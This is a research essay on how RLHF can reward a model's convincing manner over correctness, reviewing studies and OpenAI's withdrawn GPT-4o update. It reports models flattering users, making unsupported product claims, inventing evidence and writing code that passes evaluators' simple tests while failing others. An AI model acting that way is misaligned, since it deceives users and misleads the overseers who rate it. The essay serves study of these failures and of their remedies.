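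Besides selecting, training can change a model's manner without changing what it knows. On the same figures, a sender who lies half the time would gain 4.44 points by always telling the truth, and would gain as much from a manner 0.4 standard deviations more convincing. A model can usually learn an assured tone more easily than the answer to a hard question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of training as largely changing a model's style.

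### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze mathematically how training increases *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

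Here *β* is the strength of optimization. A trait becomes more common if answers with it have a larger average factor than answers without it.

In the simplest case, raters prefer an answer with the trait a fraction *p* of the time, and nothing else affects their choice. A standard reward model then gives the trait an advantage of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and training changes its odds to

new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*β*

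| How often raters prefer the trait | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 59% | 26% | 61% | 90% |

*Share of answers with the trait after training, starting from 20%. Invented example.*

Real rewards also depend on other things, and a strong enough preference for correct answers would reverse the effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that favoring correct answers on average isn't always enough, because under strong optimization a few wrong answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. They also show that training changes little if the original model almost never gives in to the user, since there is hardly any of that behavior to amplify. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and caused behavior to drift in every configuration they considered.

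Recruiting more raters averages out random errors but not a preference the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, which checks for agreement between raters miss. Lie-detection judges also largely agree about which senders look honest, but their agreement is weak evidence of who is lying.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

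Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave early evidence that raters respond to manner. They instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

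Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at .68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. The results from answers written under hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious are better evidence that manner affects how many errors people notice.

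Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. Asking raters about errors separately didn't fully solve this. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that belonged to a different question, the raters marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

Their evidence about the effect of training was preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

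### Training that made wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgments of models before and after training. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

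| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

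*Each pair gives the figure before and after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.*

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, as it is when people judge a mismatched human sender. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. So training changed more than the tone of the outputs, and it made them look more correct.

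#### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training on the reading task, the model received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, much as a judge in an ordinary lie-detection experiment has only the sender's statement.

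In a rerun of the version that used general preferences, both models were given the full passage and the language model was a newer one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original version, the predicted rating had gone up but accuracy had not.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the other two signals, although they found that the programming task also cut off some of the problems. People did accept more of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues showed them, but ordinary training might not produce such answers. The corrected experiment suggests that, at least on this task, a model learns to answer correctly when the reward model has enough information to reward correct answers.

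### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a much larger effect when they examined models trained for immediate user satisfaction. An AI shopping assistant recommended products to a customer who could see only the price. For the cheapest product, the researchers controlled whether the assistant's information said that the feature the customer wanted was present, said that it was absent, or left it out. The figures are for Llama-3-8b, a small model:

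| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. Before training, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, it had information confirming this about 73% of the time. After training, that fell to 39%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and they conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them. The size of the increase in unsupported claims may not carry over to other tasks, because the customer in this setup hopes for the cheapest product with the right feature, and an honest answer can disappoint them.

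Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revise the simple story that raters like flattery. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three sets of human preference data validated what the user had said:

| Data set | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap on false moral or interpersonal claims |
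|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

*In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap is the percentage of more agreeable preferred answers minus the percentage of less agreeable ones.*

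The preference for agreement with the user was weak overall, and often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. It was strong where the user was wrong in only some data sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them to do. The comparison can't establish this, because the data sets also differ in their questions and answers.

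A weak preference can still be harmful. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two data sets and about 52% in the third. The invented example above used the same two rates, and strong optimization turned the 59% preference into a dominant habit. How far this happens in practice depends on the model's other rewards.

Human raters aren't the only source of inappropriate agreement. When the researchers trained a small model on an AI judge's verdicts, grading rules that emphasized values such as empathy produced about 3 percentage points more of it than rules that played those values down. Across 14 finished models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

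### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

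The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of users' positive signals. Since user approval was part of both the training and the testing, a model whose manner won approval could do well in both. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over behavior problems even when users' reactions looked good.

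### What might fix the ratings

Lie-detection research suggests how well some remedies for biased ratings should work. These predictions come from studies of people judging other people, and direct tests on AI outputs could overturn them.

#### Choosing better raters

If raters can't check the facts, choosing the most skilled ones should help little. With a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in true ability, even perfectly selecting the best tenth would raise accuracy by only about 2.8 points. Selecting them with a 16-statement test would raise it by about a third of a point, because high scores on such a short test are mostly luck. When raters compare two answers, screening out the trusting ones wouldn't help much either, because even a rater who believes both answers has to pick one.

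Raters who know the subject can recognize errors that others can't. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated raters but didn't test whether they do better. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers and paid them more for correct judgments, but the trained models still misled them. The experiment had no less experienced group for comparison, so it's unclear whether experience and pay helped.

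#### Weighting ratings by confidence

The lie-detection results argue against this one too, since confidence hardly predicts accuracy and is largely a personal habit.

Training on human ratings might make raters' confidence an even worse guide to their accuracy. After the model was trained on the reading task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the students knew that the problems were hard. These figures aren't true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%. The researchers also didn't test weighting ratings by confidence. Adjusting for each rater's usual confidence might help, but only on tasks that raters are already good at.

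#### Removing or equalizing style

A developer could have a model rewrite all answers in the same neutral style before raters see them. The case for this is better, because in the human data, manner seems to account for most of the variation in who is believed. In the earlier illustration, removing half of the variance due to manner would raise honesty's share of the total from 13% to 23%, and removing nine tenths would raise it to about 60%.

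This is also an inference, because Hosking and colleagues tested whether style affects raters, not whether equalizing it makes ratings more accurate. Rewriting an answer could change its content or remove an honest expression of doubt. It also wouldn't remove invented evidence, which was one of the main ways the trained models misled readers.

#### Changing the training instead

Some remedies on the model's side have more direct support. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of imitated human judgments, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Chandna and colleagues also improved accuracy by giving the reward model the passage and making other corrections, but they did not measure the effect on people. Both remedies require a way to establish the right answer or a source that contains it.

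Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for answers that agree with the user. It is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level before training, and it otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, it would cancel the trait's advantage and keep its share at 20%. The result is mathematical and assumes idealized training. In practice, a developer would have to identify which of the user's beliefs are false, or the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

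Wen and colleagues had less success looking for signs of deception in their models' internal activity. The method they tried did little better than guessing, although it had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### One model is one sender

A study in which hundreds of people see one model's answers is like a lie-detection experiment with a single sender. Adding people can't show whether another model would have the same effect. Similarly, adding judges hardly helped when Levine et al. simulated experiments with one sender. They also say that an experiment with few stimuli can have too little statistical power even when it has many participants.

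In Wen and colleagues' experiment, error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. But both reading models started from Llama 2 7B, and there was only one programming model. The 250 questions in each task are like many statements from the same sender. They limit the effect of any one odd answer, but the result could still depend on an unusual model.

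The replication gives evidence for this concern. Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the newer model and minor corrections, but with the passages still cut short. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising predicted ratings and falling accuracy had already disappeared. They also changed how the model reasoned before answering, so they can't attribute the disappearance to the new model alone.

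Suppose the effect of training on how often people accept wrong answers varies across models, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A study of one model could then easily miss the average effect by 10 points, however many people took part. The standard error would fall to about 4.5 points with five models and about 2.7 with 14. These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from the same family share data and training methods, so 14 of them may provide less information than 14 unrelated people would.

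Testing one model is enough when the question is about that model. A company about to release an update needs to know how that update behaves, much as an employer may need to know whether a particular person is honest. But the result can't show what RLHF does in general, and it may not apply to the company's next version.

### Raters who can check

Raters, however, don't have to work like laboratory judges, because a developer can give them sources, software and time. Outside the lab, people usually discover lies through evidence and other people, and raters can do the same. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid raters, who follow a developer's instructions, from ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that we can learn much about training on paid ratings from Wen and colleagues' experiment.

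The human figures suggest even a little checking could make a large difference. If each rater checked one answer in five, always found out whether it was true, and judged the rest like the people in Bond and DePaulo's data, honesty's share of the combined variance would rise from 13% to about 68%. Checking one answer in ten would raise it to about 43%.

The reading task supports this reply more than it first seems to. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The researchers took their "correct" answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so they treated ordinary readers with enough time as reliable enough to set the standard.

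In the programming task, the students could run the programs and spent about nine minutes on each. They spent slightly longer after the model was trained than before, yet they accepted more wrong programs. They usually wrote only a few simple tests, and the researchers had trained the model to pass simple tests because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on them. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%. If raters always check the same things, training can teach a model to get those things right while leaving errors in what they don't check.
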